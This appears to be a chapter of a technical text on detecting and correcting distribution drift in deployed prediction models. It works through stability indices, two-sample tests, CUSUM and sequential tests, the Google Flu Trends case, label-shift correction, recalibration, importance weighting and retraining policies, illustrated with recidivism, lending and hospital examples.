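The index raises an alarm only under covariate shift, the one change that leaves the tool's percentages correct. Under concept shift, the index is zero even though the high group's risk has halved.

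The customary levels have a further problem, which is that analysts use them without reference to error rates, as Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average index of roughly

(B − 1) × (1/N + 1/M)

for B bins, N old cases and M new ones. With ten bins, a very large training set and 50 new cases, this comes to 0.18, which already calls for a closer look. With two bins and 1,200 cases on each side it is only 0.0017. The 0.016 in the example is more than nine times as large, and an ordinary significance test would detect the change easily (p = 0.002). So the same fixed level is too low for small samples and too high for large ones.

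In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed, drawing each day's cases at random from a dataset of about 30,000 adults with 14 inputs. With an alarm level of 0.2 and 50 cases a day, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days. It did so on 29 days with 100 cases, about 12 with 150, fewer than two with 200 and none with 300. With 100 cases, chance should produce an average index of only 0.09, so something else probably contributed. The 14 inputs give 14 chances a day to pass 0.2, and the logarithm in the index can become very large when a bin is almost empty.

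### Two-sample tests and domain classifiers

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between old and new cases would be if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one input at a time. If 30% of the old defendants and 42% of the new ones are under 25, the gap at that age is 12 percentage points, and the test uses the largest such gap at any age. An analyst who tests many inputs will get some false alarms by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces these by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so with 14 tests and an overall level of 5%, each test uses a level of about 0.36%.

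Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares all the inputs together. It uses a formula for the similarity of two cases and calculates

average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new

which is close to zero if the two groups have the same distribution.

An analyst can also train a model, called a domain classifier, to tell old cases from new ones, using half the data for training and the other half for testing. If half the test cases are old and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 54% would be fairly strong evidence of a change. The cases it most confidently labels as new also help to show what changed. In Washington, they might have been people with long records and no recorded violations of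 supervision, which would have led an analyst to check data entry.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such methods on handwritten digits and small photographs, after adding noise, rotating images or removing part of one class. The best method overall applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to the existing model's output probabilities rather than to the images. The table shows how often two of the methods detected a shift, averaged over all the kinds of shift tested.

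| New images | Tests on the model's outputs | Domain classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% |

These averages combine very different results. Tests on the model's outputs detected large shifts 82% of the time with 100 images, but small shifts only 54% of the time even with 10,000.

Singh's newer comparison favours the plain Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for tabular data. When the simulation gradually added up to 20 years to people's ages, the test detected drift on up to 90% of the affected days. The domain classifier detected it on at most 46%, and maximum mean discrepancy with its default settings on almost none. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without it. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, both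 numbers are well below the 1.5 false alarms expected over 30 days from even a single daily test at the 5% level. The study is much better evidence about the stability index than about the correction.

### Why inputs cannot rule out concept shift

A test that compares only old and new inputs cannot detect a change in P(Y | X) if P(X) stays the same. The new inputs follow the same distribution as the old ones, so the chance of an alarm is the same as if nothing had changed. In this case, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm 5% of the time, regardless of sample size.

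Even when the inputs do change, they don't reveal how wrong the model has become. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new cases from their inputs without an assumption about the kind of shift. The 1,200-person example makes this concrete. An analyst sees the share of high scores fall to 43.75%. If this is covariate shift, the new reoffending rate is

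0.4375 × 60% + 0.5625 × 20% = 37.5%

and the tool is right. If it is label shift, the rate is 25%, and the tool predicts half as many reoffenders again as there are. Both explanations fit the same inputs perfectly.

Methods that claim to detect falling accuracy without outcomes all depend on such an assumption. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, which measures disagreement between versions of a model. D3M draws many plausible sets of weights for the model's last layer, counts how often each resulting version's predictions differ from the main model's, and keeps the highest rate. Repeating this on held-out old data gives a normal range, and an unusually high rate on a new batch triggers an alarm. D3M assumes that versions which agree on familiar cases will disagree on cases the training data did not prepare them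 for.

On three datasets in which accuracy was known to fall, D3M detected the change in 69%, 74% and 99% of tests with 50 new cases each. The heart disease result, 69%, varied widely between runs. The researchers also trained a model to predict deaths from hospital records dated before 2018 and tested it on each later half-year. Its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. That is useful in a hospital where staff already ignore too many warnings. But D3M uses only inputs, so if the same patients began to die at twice the rate, its result would not change.

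### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, the simplest check is to add up the predicted probabilities and compare the total with what happened. In the label-shift example the tool predicts 450 reoffenders and there are 300. If its percentages were right, the standard deviation of the total would be

√(525 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 675 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 15.3

so the result is almost ten standard deviations too low. Even 100 people would probably be enough, with about 25 reoffenders against a prediction of 37.5, a gap of 2.8 standard deviations.

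Other common measures miss this drift. The AUC stays at 0.71. If the tool classifies everyone with a high score as a future reoffender, it is wrong about 30% of people before the shift and 31% after it. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), even improves, from 0.20 to 0.18. Most people do not reoffend, and the tool gives most of them a low risk, so a lower base rate reduces the average squared error even though the predicted percentages become badly wrong. To catch this, a monitor has to track whether the tool's predictions are too high or too low.

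The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does so case by case. For predictions that may be too high, it is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (pₜ − yₜ) − k)

where pₜ is the predicted probability for case t, yₜ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not, and k is a small allowance. An alarm follows when S passes a limit h. While the predictions are right, the errors average zero and the allowance keeps pulling the sum back down. With k = 0.05 and h = 10, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm in 7,000 cases for the tool in the example. After the shift, predictions exceed outcomes by an average of 0.125, so the sum rises by about 0.075 per person and reaches the limit after roughly 133 people. A second sum with the signs reversed detects predictions that are too low.

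Control charts track a model's error rate. If a model normally gets 20% of cases wrong, the rate in a month with 100 cases has a standard error of 4 points, so a chart with limits at three standard errors would raise an alarm above 32%. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. The window therefore grows in stable periods, which makes the average more precise, and shrinks after a change.

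### Sequential tests

Testing repeatedly for drift makes a false alarm more likely. An agency that runs an independent test at the 5% level every month has a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a similar problem with a standard confidence bound at the 10% level. The false alarm rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but soon passed 10% when they checked after every new observation.

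Their own method is a sequential test, which allows checking at any time. It works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of error between 0 and 1, a tolerance ε for how much worse the model may get, and a total false-alarm probability δ. Split δ into two halves.
2. Calculate the model's average error on held-out old cases, and use the first half of δ to find an upper bound U on its true error there.
3. Each time a new outcome arrives, calculate the average error on all new cases so far. Use the second half of δ to find a lower bound Lₜ that holds at every point in time simultaneously.
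4. If Lₜ > U + ε, raise an alarm. Otherwise wait for the next outcome.

If the average error never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ, even if it runs forever. This bound also holds if the new cases keep drifting, as long as they are independent of each other.

The alarm is slower as a result. For a model with an error rate of 20% on 1,000 old cases, a tolerance of 5 points and δ = 5%, the simplest bound (Hoeffding's inequality) adds √(ln 40 ÷ 2,000), or 4.3 points, to the alarm threshold. An alarm therefore requires evidence that the error rate is above 29.3%, not 25%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that reduce this margin.

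Averaging over all new cases also delays detection. Suppose a model has handled 1,000 new cases with an error rate of 20% when the rate jumps to 40%. The running average does not pass 25% until another 333 cases have come in, and the test needs still more to confirm the increase. Starting a new test at every time point avoids this delay, but the guarantee is then an average of at least 1/δ observations between false alarms, which is only 20 for δ = 5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports that one such scheme detects larger increases in error sooner on average.

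### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used the volume of certain searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically published the official figure about two weeks later, so Google could soon check each estimate. This gave it an unusually good opportunity to detect drift, but its estimates were still too high for two years.

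The developers had looked among 50 million search terms for those that best fitted 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will fit by chance or because they also peak in winter, and the developers had to remove terms about high school basketball by hand. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season. Google updated the model that year and kept that version until October 2013, when it announced a few changes. In the 2011–12 season the model overestimated flu by more than 50%. In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that its estimates were more than double the CDC's.

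From 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. The chance of this would be about 1 in 10²¹ if each week were an independent coin toss, but one week's error helped predict the next. To allow for this, an analyst could divide the 108 weeks into 27 blocks of four and count a block as high if at least three of its weeks were. The other eight weeks can keep at most four blocks from being high, so at least 23 were. If the blocks are independent and the model is equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of that is below 1 in 6,000. With nine blocks of twelve weeks, at least eight were mostly high, which has a 2% chance under the same assumptions.

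The check could have detected the drift by early September 2012, when the necessary CDC figures would have been available, five months before the *Nature* report. If four of the eight exceptions fell in the first year, at least 11 of its 13 four-week blocks were high, a result with a probability of about 1%. An analyst who had repeated the check since 2009 would have needed a stricter limit, for the reasons given above. Comparing the model with a simple alternative would have revealed the problem just as clearly. A forecast from earlier CDC figures and the time of year had an average error 36% smaller than Google's, and even three-week-old CDC data predicted current flu better than Google's model did.

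Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of the model's errors than the popular explanation, which is that alarming news coverage in the 2012–13 season led healthy people to search for flu. The coverage may have contributed, but the errors began in 2011, and the model had come through earlier flu scares. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional searches, which could lead someone who typed "flu" to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as fever now returned possible diagnoses. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell closely with the model's errors. This is fairly good circumstantial evidence, but outsiders could not test it directly because Google never published the model's 45 search terms.

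If that explanation is right, the same amount of illness led to more searches than before. This change would have been hard to detect by monitoring search volume alone, because a real increase in flu also raises search volume.

### Late, selective and scarce outcomes

Few agencies learn their outcomes in two weeks. An alarm can come only after an agency has scored enough people since the drift began and learned their outcomes. An agency that scores 100 people a month would have enough cases for the CUSUM described above in six weeks, but under Washington's four-year rule the alarm would come more than four years after the drift began. By then the agency would have scored about 5,000 people with the outdated tool.

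A shorter follow-up lets analysts detect drift sooner. In Washington, about 64% of adults who reoffended within three years did so in the first year, so a tool that predicts a 40% reoffending rate over three years implies a rate of about 26% after one. An analyst can compare this with one-year results, assuming the timing of reoffending has not changed. If courts slowed down, as they did in 2020, convictions would come later and the tool would appear to overpredict. Every case also needs the same length of follow-up. Reoffenders are counted as soon as they are convicted, but non-reoffenders can be counted only when the period ends, so a tally of all outcomes known so far would exaggerate reoffending.

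A monitor can signal drift when the underlying risk has not changed, because decisions affect which outcomes are observed. Suppose a tool gives 100 defendants the same score, but half have a 20% risk of missing court and the other half have a 40% risk. If a judge releases everyone, 30% miss court. If a new judge recognises the riskier half and jails them, the rate among those released falls to 20%, and the tool, which still predicts 30%, appears to overestimate missed court dates by 50%. Treatment that prevents a predicted death has the same effect on a hospital's monitor.

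Small groups are hard to monitor because their error rates are estimated from few cases. With 1,200 cases and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is 1.2 points, but for a subgroup of 60 it is 5.2. An agency that checks 20 such subgroups with a Bonferroni correction needs a gap of about three standard errors, or 16 points, to flag any of them. Checking only the total can miss drift in subgroups, because predictions that are too high for one group can cancel out predictions that are too low for another.

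Where outcomes are merely expensive, another model can supply some of them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas in this way. In its basic form, their estimate of the error rate is

rate by model-made labels on unlabelled cases + (true rate − rate by model-made labels) on labelled cases

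If the labelling model finds errors in 12% of the unlabelled cases, and in the labelled cases it finds errors in 10% while people find them in 15%, the estimated error rate is 12 + (15 − 10) = 17%. This correction removes the labelling model's bias on average, however poor the model is, so the guarantee against false alarms still holds.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a language model that answered questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. From step 200 they introduced questions the model could not answer, and its average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The test with human labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530, and the new method at about step 500, or about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labelling model. In a separate test on images, a monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm. The gain is modest, and the method helps only where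 someone can supply a true label now, such as a doctor who reads a scan, because no labelling model can determine whether a person released yesterday will reoffend.

### Comparisons of outcome-based detectors

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 detectors on seven real datasets. The researchers shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced a change at a known point. The table gives each detector's average rank for sudden changes, from 1 (best) to 14 (worst).

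| Detector | Data used | Inputs rearranged | Labels changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEED | Prediction errors | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| STEPD | Prediction errors | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| ADWIN | Prediction errors | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| CUSUM | Prediction errors | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 1.0 | 13.1 |

ABCD(X), which uses only inputs, ranked first at detecting rearranged inputs and close to last at detecting changed labels, as expected from the argument about concept shift. But its average rank was only 12.7 when the researchers changed the inputs in a different way, by removing cases in which one input was above its median. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones, which matters for courts and hospitals because many of the changes there took years.

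In a second benchmark, *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) tested ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most drifts but was prone to false alarms, while a control chart called DDM had few false alarms but reacted slowly. CUSUM was among the fastest. SEED, the overall winner in Cerqueira and colleagues' study, was among the detectors with more false alarms. The results probably differ partly because Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on other datasets, while Iovine and colleagues kept the default settings.

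The model a detector monitors can matter more than the choice of detector. On one artificial dataset, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM raised a false alarm about once in 238,000 cases when it monitored one kind of model, and once in 1,400 when it monitored another. An agency can't safely pick a detector from a published ranking, and would do better to test detectors by replaying its own past records with a known change added. Both studies also assume that each outcome arrives immediately after the prediction, so their detection times are far too optimistic for outcomes such as reoffending.

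### Harmful and harmless drift

Given enough data, a two-sample test will detect changes too small to matter. With a million cases in each sample, a change in the share of women from 50% to 50.2% is statistically significant. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference even between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers usually treat as random samples from the same source. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The team's method for judging harm classed the difference as harmless.

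That method uses the domain classifier to find the new cases least like the old ones, has people label them, and checks whether the model gets them right. It needs true labels for only a thousandth to a hundredth as many cases as the full sample contains. But because it tests the model on the least familiar cases, it would miss a concept shift among ordinary ones.

People are also poor at guessing which changes are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of digits in several ways and ran their sequential test on a network trained on clean images. Moving the digit within the frame looks least serious to a person, but it was the only change that consistently pushed the error rate past their tolerance of 10 points. They count a change as harmful only if it raises an error measure chosen by the user. A user who chose the Brier score would therefore class the label shift in the 1,200-person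 example as an improvement.

The right measure depends on the decision. A probation department with a fixed number of places for close supervision could reasonably keep using the scores after that shift, because the ranking is intact. A court that detains anyone whose risk is above 50% would detain all 525 people with high scores, even though their true risk is 43%. The court therefore needs new percentages (see *Correcting for drift*).

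## Correcting for drift

An analyst who finds drift can change one number in a model, refit the whole model, or do something in between. A smaller change works only if more of the pattern in the old data still holds.

### Correcting the odds for label shift

Under label shift, the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, so the model needs only a new base rate. The correction uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If π is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives

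P(Y = 1 | X) / P(Y = 0 | X) = [P(X | Y = 1) / P(X | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket has the same value in both periods. Writing the equation for the old base rate π₀ and the new one π₁, and dividing one by the other, removes that bracket:

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

In the 1,200-person example, the base rate fell from 40% to 25%, so the odds fell from 2/3 to 1/3. The correction therefore halves everyone's odds, which gives the true rate in each of the two groups. A risk of 60% means odds of 1.5, which become 0.75, or a risk of 0.75 ÷ 1.75 = 43%. A risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, which become 0.125, or a risk of 11%.

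The formula introduces errors if the links between inputs and outcome have changed. In the concept-shift version of the example, a treatment programme halved reoffending in the high-scoring group only. The base rate again fell to 25%, so the formula again gives 43% for the high-scoring group and 11% for the low-scoring group, but the true rates are 30% and 20%. The tool's original 20% for the low-scoring group was right, and the correction cuts it to little more than half the true rate. Under covariate shift, both of the original percentages were right, and the correction makes both wrong.

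### Estimating the base rate without outcomes

An agency that has to wait years for outcomes can still estimate the new base rate, because under label shift the share of high scores depends on it. In the example, three-quarters of reoffenders and one-third of other people score high, so

share of high scores = 3/4 × π₁ + 1/3 × (1 − π₁)

The share among the new people is 43.75%, which gives π₁ = 25%. This is called the confusion-matrix method, after the table of a model's correct and incorrect classifications.

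The estimate is less precise than a count of real outcomes. With 1,200 new people, its standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.25 for a count. The method also works only if the shift is label shift. In the concept-shift version, half the new people still score high, so the method returns the old base rate of 40%. In the covariate-shift version, only 12.5% score high and the method returns −50%, which is impossible, so the analyst can at least tell that the assumption is wrong.

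A second method, expectation maximization (EM), uses the predicted probabilities themselves:

1. Start with the old base rate.
2. Correct every new person's probability with the odds formula.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the base rate stops changing.

In the example the estimate moves from 40% to 37.5%, 35.5% and 33.8%, and eventually settles at 25%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proved that the quantity EM maximizes has no false peaks where EM could get stuck. On handwritten digits, small photographs and eye scans, EM beat two newer methods that retrain the model, provided the researchers first calibrated the model on held-out old data. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the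 model must also be reasonably accurate, a condition that later work rarely mentions. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) describes a version that updates the estimate as each case arrives.

### Recalibrating with new outcomes

Once some outcomes are available, an analyst can fit the correction to them instead of deriving it from an assumption. The usual form is

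new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

An intercept update estimates a and keeps b at 1. The odds correction above is an intercept update with a = ln(1/2) = −0.69. An update that also estimates b spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. Neither update changes the ranking of the predictions, as long as b is positive.

With a = −0.97 and b = 0.30, this formula corrects even the concept-shift version of the example, changing 60% to 30% and leaving 20% unchanged. But this works only because the tool has two scores, and a straight line can pass through any two points. In a tool with many inputs, the formula cannot correct changes in the individual weights, like those between the Chicago birth cohorts. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises that researchers may then have to re-estimate those weights.

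Estimating more weights takes more data. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested this on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant in the United States. They fitted it to 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died, and applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2% died. Every quarter they updated the model in one of several ways and tested it on the next quarter's patients. The slope below is the medical calibration slope, for which 1 is ideal.

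| Quarterly update | Data used | AUC | Slope | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 |
| Intercept | Newest quarter | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.113 |
| Intercept and slope | Newest quarter | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.113 |
| All weights | Newest quarter | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.118 |
| All weights | Newest eight quarters | 0.602 | 0.76 | 0.113 |

Recalibration changes the AUC slightly because the AUC is calculated on patients pooled from different quarters. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths, far too few to estimate the 15 numbers needed for a full refit. With two years of data, the refit performed as well as the intercept update but never better.

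The comparison makes every kind of update look better than it would be in practice, because it doesn't account for the delay in observing outcomes. The model tested on patients from the spring of 2010 was trained on data showing which of the previous winter's patients had died by early 2011. In practice, each update would have to wait a year for those outcomes.

### Importance weighting for covariate shift

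Covariate shift leaves P(Y | X) alone, so a model that was accurate for every kind of person needs no repair. Many models are not. A simple formula has to compromise between groups, and it compromises in favour of the groups that were common in the training data. Importance weighting refits the model to the old cases but counts each one according to how common its kind has become:

minimize Σ w(xᵢ) × error on case i, where w(x) = P₁(x) / P₀(x)

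If people under 25 made up 10% of the old cases and make up 30% of the new ones, each old case under 25 counts three times. The method doesn't require outcomes for the new cases. A domain classifier, the drift test trained to tell old cases from new ones, can supply the weights, because its odds that a case is new are proportional to the weight w(x).

Large weights leave the model dependent on a few old cases, or even on one, as *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

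(Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

Suppose 12 of 1,200 old cases belong to a kind that makes up half of the new ones. Those 12 each get a weight of 50, and the other 1,188 each get a weight of about 0.5. The effective sample size is 48, so the refitted model is about as unstable as one fitted to 48 cases. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends using fewer inputs when this happens, since old and new cases look more alike when compared on fewer characteristics.

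Analysts can also make the weights less extreme by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half turns a weight of 50 into about 7, which corrects less of the drift but makes the result more stable. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on unknowns such as how severe the shift is and how far the model's form is from the truth.

If the old data contain no case of some new kind, P₀(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. *Stratified Learning* (2021) therefore requires the old cases to cover the whole range of the new ones. Reweighting cannot add patients with COVID-19 to hospital data from 2018, or people with vacated drug convictions to Washington's old records.

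### How much old data to keep

Retraining requires the fewest assumptions about what has stayed the same, but the developer has to decide how far back the data should go. Using more years of data reduces chance error but adds outdated cases. Suppose 400 people a year receive a certain score, about 30% of them reoffend, and this rate falls by one percentage point each year. The table shows the error, in percentage points, in estimating next year's rate from the most recent years. The calculation assumes, for simplicity, that outcomes are known within a year.

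| Years of data | Error from drift | Typical error from chance | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 5.5 |

Two years is best here. With only 100 people a year, the best choice would be three years, and with no drift it would be all ten.

Down-weighting is a smoother alternative, in which each year counts for a fixed fraction of the year after it. Under steady drift it is no more accurate than a window. For example, if each year counts one-third as much as the next, and the records go back far enough, the estimate has the same error from drift and the same random error as a two-year window. Its advantage is that no year drops out all at once. Either method can discard older data that would be useful when old conditions return, as mortgage lenders would find in a downturn if they had kept only data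 from a housing boom.

In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied how the AUC changes as a developer adds older data. They first simulated 50 periods with 5,000 cases each, trained a logistic regression on a growing number of past periods, and tested it on the latest one. With no shift, more data helped a little at first and then made no difference. Covariate shift alone did no harm, as theory predicts for a model of the correct form. Under concept shift, the AUC held steady at first and then fell as the training window grew.

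Researchers used the records of 1,307,789 students who entered 23 American community colleges between 2010 and 2021 to train and test models that predicted whether a student would return for a second year. Each college's test set was its 2021 entrants. The training data began with 2020 entrants and then added progressively earlier years. Adding older data modestly improved the AUC at some colleges, made little difference at others, and at others raised it at first and then lowered it.

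The evidence that concept shift caused the declines is mixed. Across all the colleges, neither measured concept shift nor measured covariate shift had a statistically significant main effect on the AUC. When the researchers split the training sets into thirds by size, concept shift had a clear negative effect in the largest third (p = 0.003). That fits the calculation above, since drift matters most when there is little chance error, but the result is only suggestive because the split was made after a null result. All the findings also come from a single test year in the middle of the pandemic. The safer conclusion is that developers can't know in advance whether older data will help, and should test several training windows on the most recent cases with known outcomes.

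### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

An agency can retrain its model every year, whether or not anything has changed, or wait for a monitor to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared these policies on 1,347,681 loans made between 2007 and 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. They trained a model on the loans made before 2010 and tested it over nine yearly periods. They assigned a cost of 5 units to each retraining and 1 unit to each recalibration.

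The alarm policy compares each year's loans with those of recent years. If the inputs have changed little, it does nothing. If they have changed moderately, it recalibrates the model, but only when the predictions have also become inaccurate. If they have changed a lot, it retrains the model. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates.

| Policy | Average AUC | Calibration error | Cost |
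| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 9 |
| Retrain every year on three years of loans | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 45 |
| Update on an alarm | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 12 |

The alarm policy, which retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice, achieved about 60% of the AUC improvement of yearly retraining at roughly a quarter of the cost. The policy's reported cost is 12, but the paper's prices for those three updates add up to 7, so the 12 probably includes the initial training, which is not counted for the policy of never updating. For calibration, yearly recalibration was better value, since it was nearly as accurate as yearly retraining at a fifth of the cost.

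Rahman and Tabassum emphasize a different result, that the alarm policy had the smallest year-to-year changes in AUC and calibration error. But yearly retraining did almost as well (0.031 against 0.029 on their measure), and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. They also chose the alarm levels by trying many combinations on the same nine years, so a lender who had to set them in advance would probably do worse. The test also relies on outcomes being known immediately. The model for 2015 was trained on loans made up to December 2014, when nobody could yet know which of the newest borrowers would default.

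Evidence from medicine gives some support for updating models to correct for drift. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study in which monitoring a model of kidney injury after a heart procedure led to one retraining and two recalibrations over six years. The updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overpredicted risk.

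There is less evidence for courts. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) recommends that courts train models on local data and update them periodically. It tested how well models transferred between Kentucky and a Florida county, so its results support local training much better than periodic updating.

An alarm is also unnecessary when the date of a change is known, as with the Boston hospital's switch of software. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that hospitals keep a team to watch for such changes, including new treatment guidelines. Monitoring then has to detect only unannounced changes, and complaints from staff are the last resort. The drawback is the cost of experts who know both the models and the hospital's plans.

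### Methods meant to withstand future change

A more ambitious aim is to train a model once so that it keeps working as the world changes. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark, *Wild-Time*, to test methods for doing this on six tasks from five datasets. They trained models on data from earlier years, then compared how well the models did on held-out cases from those years and on cases from later years. The figures below are percentages of correct predictions, except those for hospital deaths, which are AUCs multiplied by 100.

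| Task | Ordinary training, same years | Ordinary training, later years | Best other method, later years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex of pupils in yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
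| Field of research papers, from their titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

The paper reports an average loss of 20%, though these figures for ordinary training average about 15%. Part of the loss on the hospital tasks may come from a change in how diagnoses were recorded, because the inputs were diagnosis codes and the coding system changed in 2015, during the later years.

The 13 methods included ordinary training, methods that look for patterns common to every period, and methods that train on one period after another while limiting the loss of what was learned earlier. None of the others was consistently better than ordinary training. The last column overstates the performance a developer could expect, because it shows the best method for each task. A developer has to choose a method before seeing the later years, and the benchmark gave no reliable way to do so. For example, EWC, which limits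 changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data, was best for hospital returns and research papers, but on hospital deaths it scored 62.1, more than ten points below ordinary training.

More recently, researchers have tried to teach models how data tend to drift. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, trained a neural network on about 30 million artificial datasets in which the causal links between variables changed over time. The trained network takes in a whole real dataset with dates and predicts new cases without further training. If a link has been weakening in the dated examples, the network can account for further weakening.

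Across 18 test datasets, the AUC on later cases was 0.832, against 0.786 for the strongest competitor. But eight of the 18 were artificial, and most of the gain came from those:

| Test datasets | AUC, best competitor | AUC, new method | Accuracy, best competitor | Accuracy, new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 artificial | 0.749 | 0.844 | 66.5% | 75.4% |
| 10 real | 0.820 | 0.822 | 71.2% | 73.6% |

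On real data, the difference in AUC is well within the margin of error. The improvement in calibration is more convincing, with an average error of 6.2 percentage points instead of 8.3. The method is limited to fairly small datasets, and extrapolation helps only if the future continues a trend. Washington's records from before 2021, for example, contained no sign of the ruling that voided the state's drug possession law.

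Holzinger and Colletti asked instead whether some types of network lose less accuracy over time than others. On the yearbook photographs, networks designed to pick out local details of an image were the most accurate, at about 93% for the years they had trained on, but lost about 14 points on later years. The simplest network, which has no built-in information about how pixels relate, lost only 7. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the difference to the reliance on local details, because those that best separate the sexes in one decade, such as hairstyles, are among the first to change.

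The simplest networks lost less accuracy, but the detailed ones still did better on later years, getting 79% right compared with 62%. The more accurate networks lost their lead only over very long gaps, when every network was close to guessing. On research papers, where all the models relied on the same pretrained language network, most types of model lost about 3 points. Someone who plans to retrain within a few years would therefore do well to choose the most accurate model and ignore how fast it decays.

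### Modelling the policy itself

A model can also include what officials do. If A stands for their action, such as sending a reminder or ordering supervision, then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(A | X) × P(Y | X, A)

where the sum runs over the possible actions. A new policy changes P(A | X), the chance that a given person receives each action. If people respond to the action as before, P(Y | X, A) stays the same, and the developer can work out the new risk before any new outcomes arrive. This is one answer to the Lucas critique, because it separates what the policy changes from what it leaves alone.

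Suppose a court texts reminders to 30% of its high-scoring defendants. Of those, 20% miss a court date, compared with 40% of the others. The overall rate is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%

If the court extends reminders to everyone, this reasoning predicts that the rate will fall to 20%.

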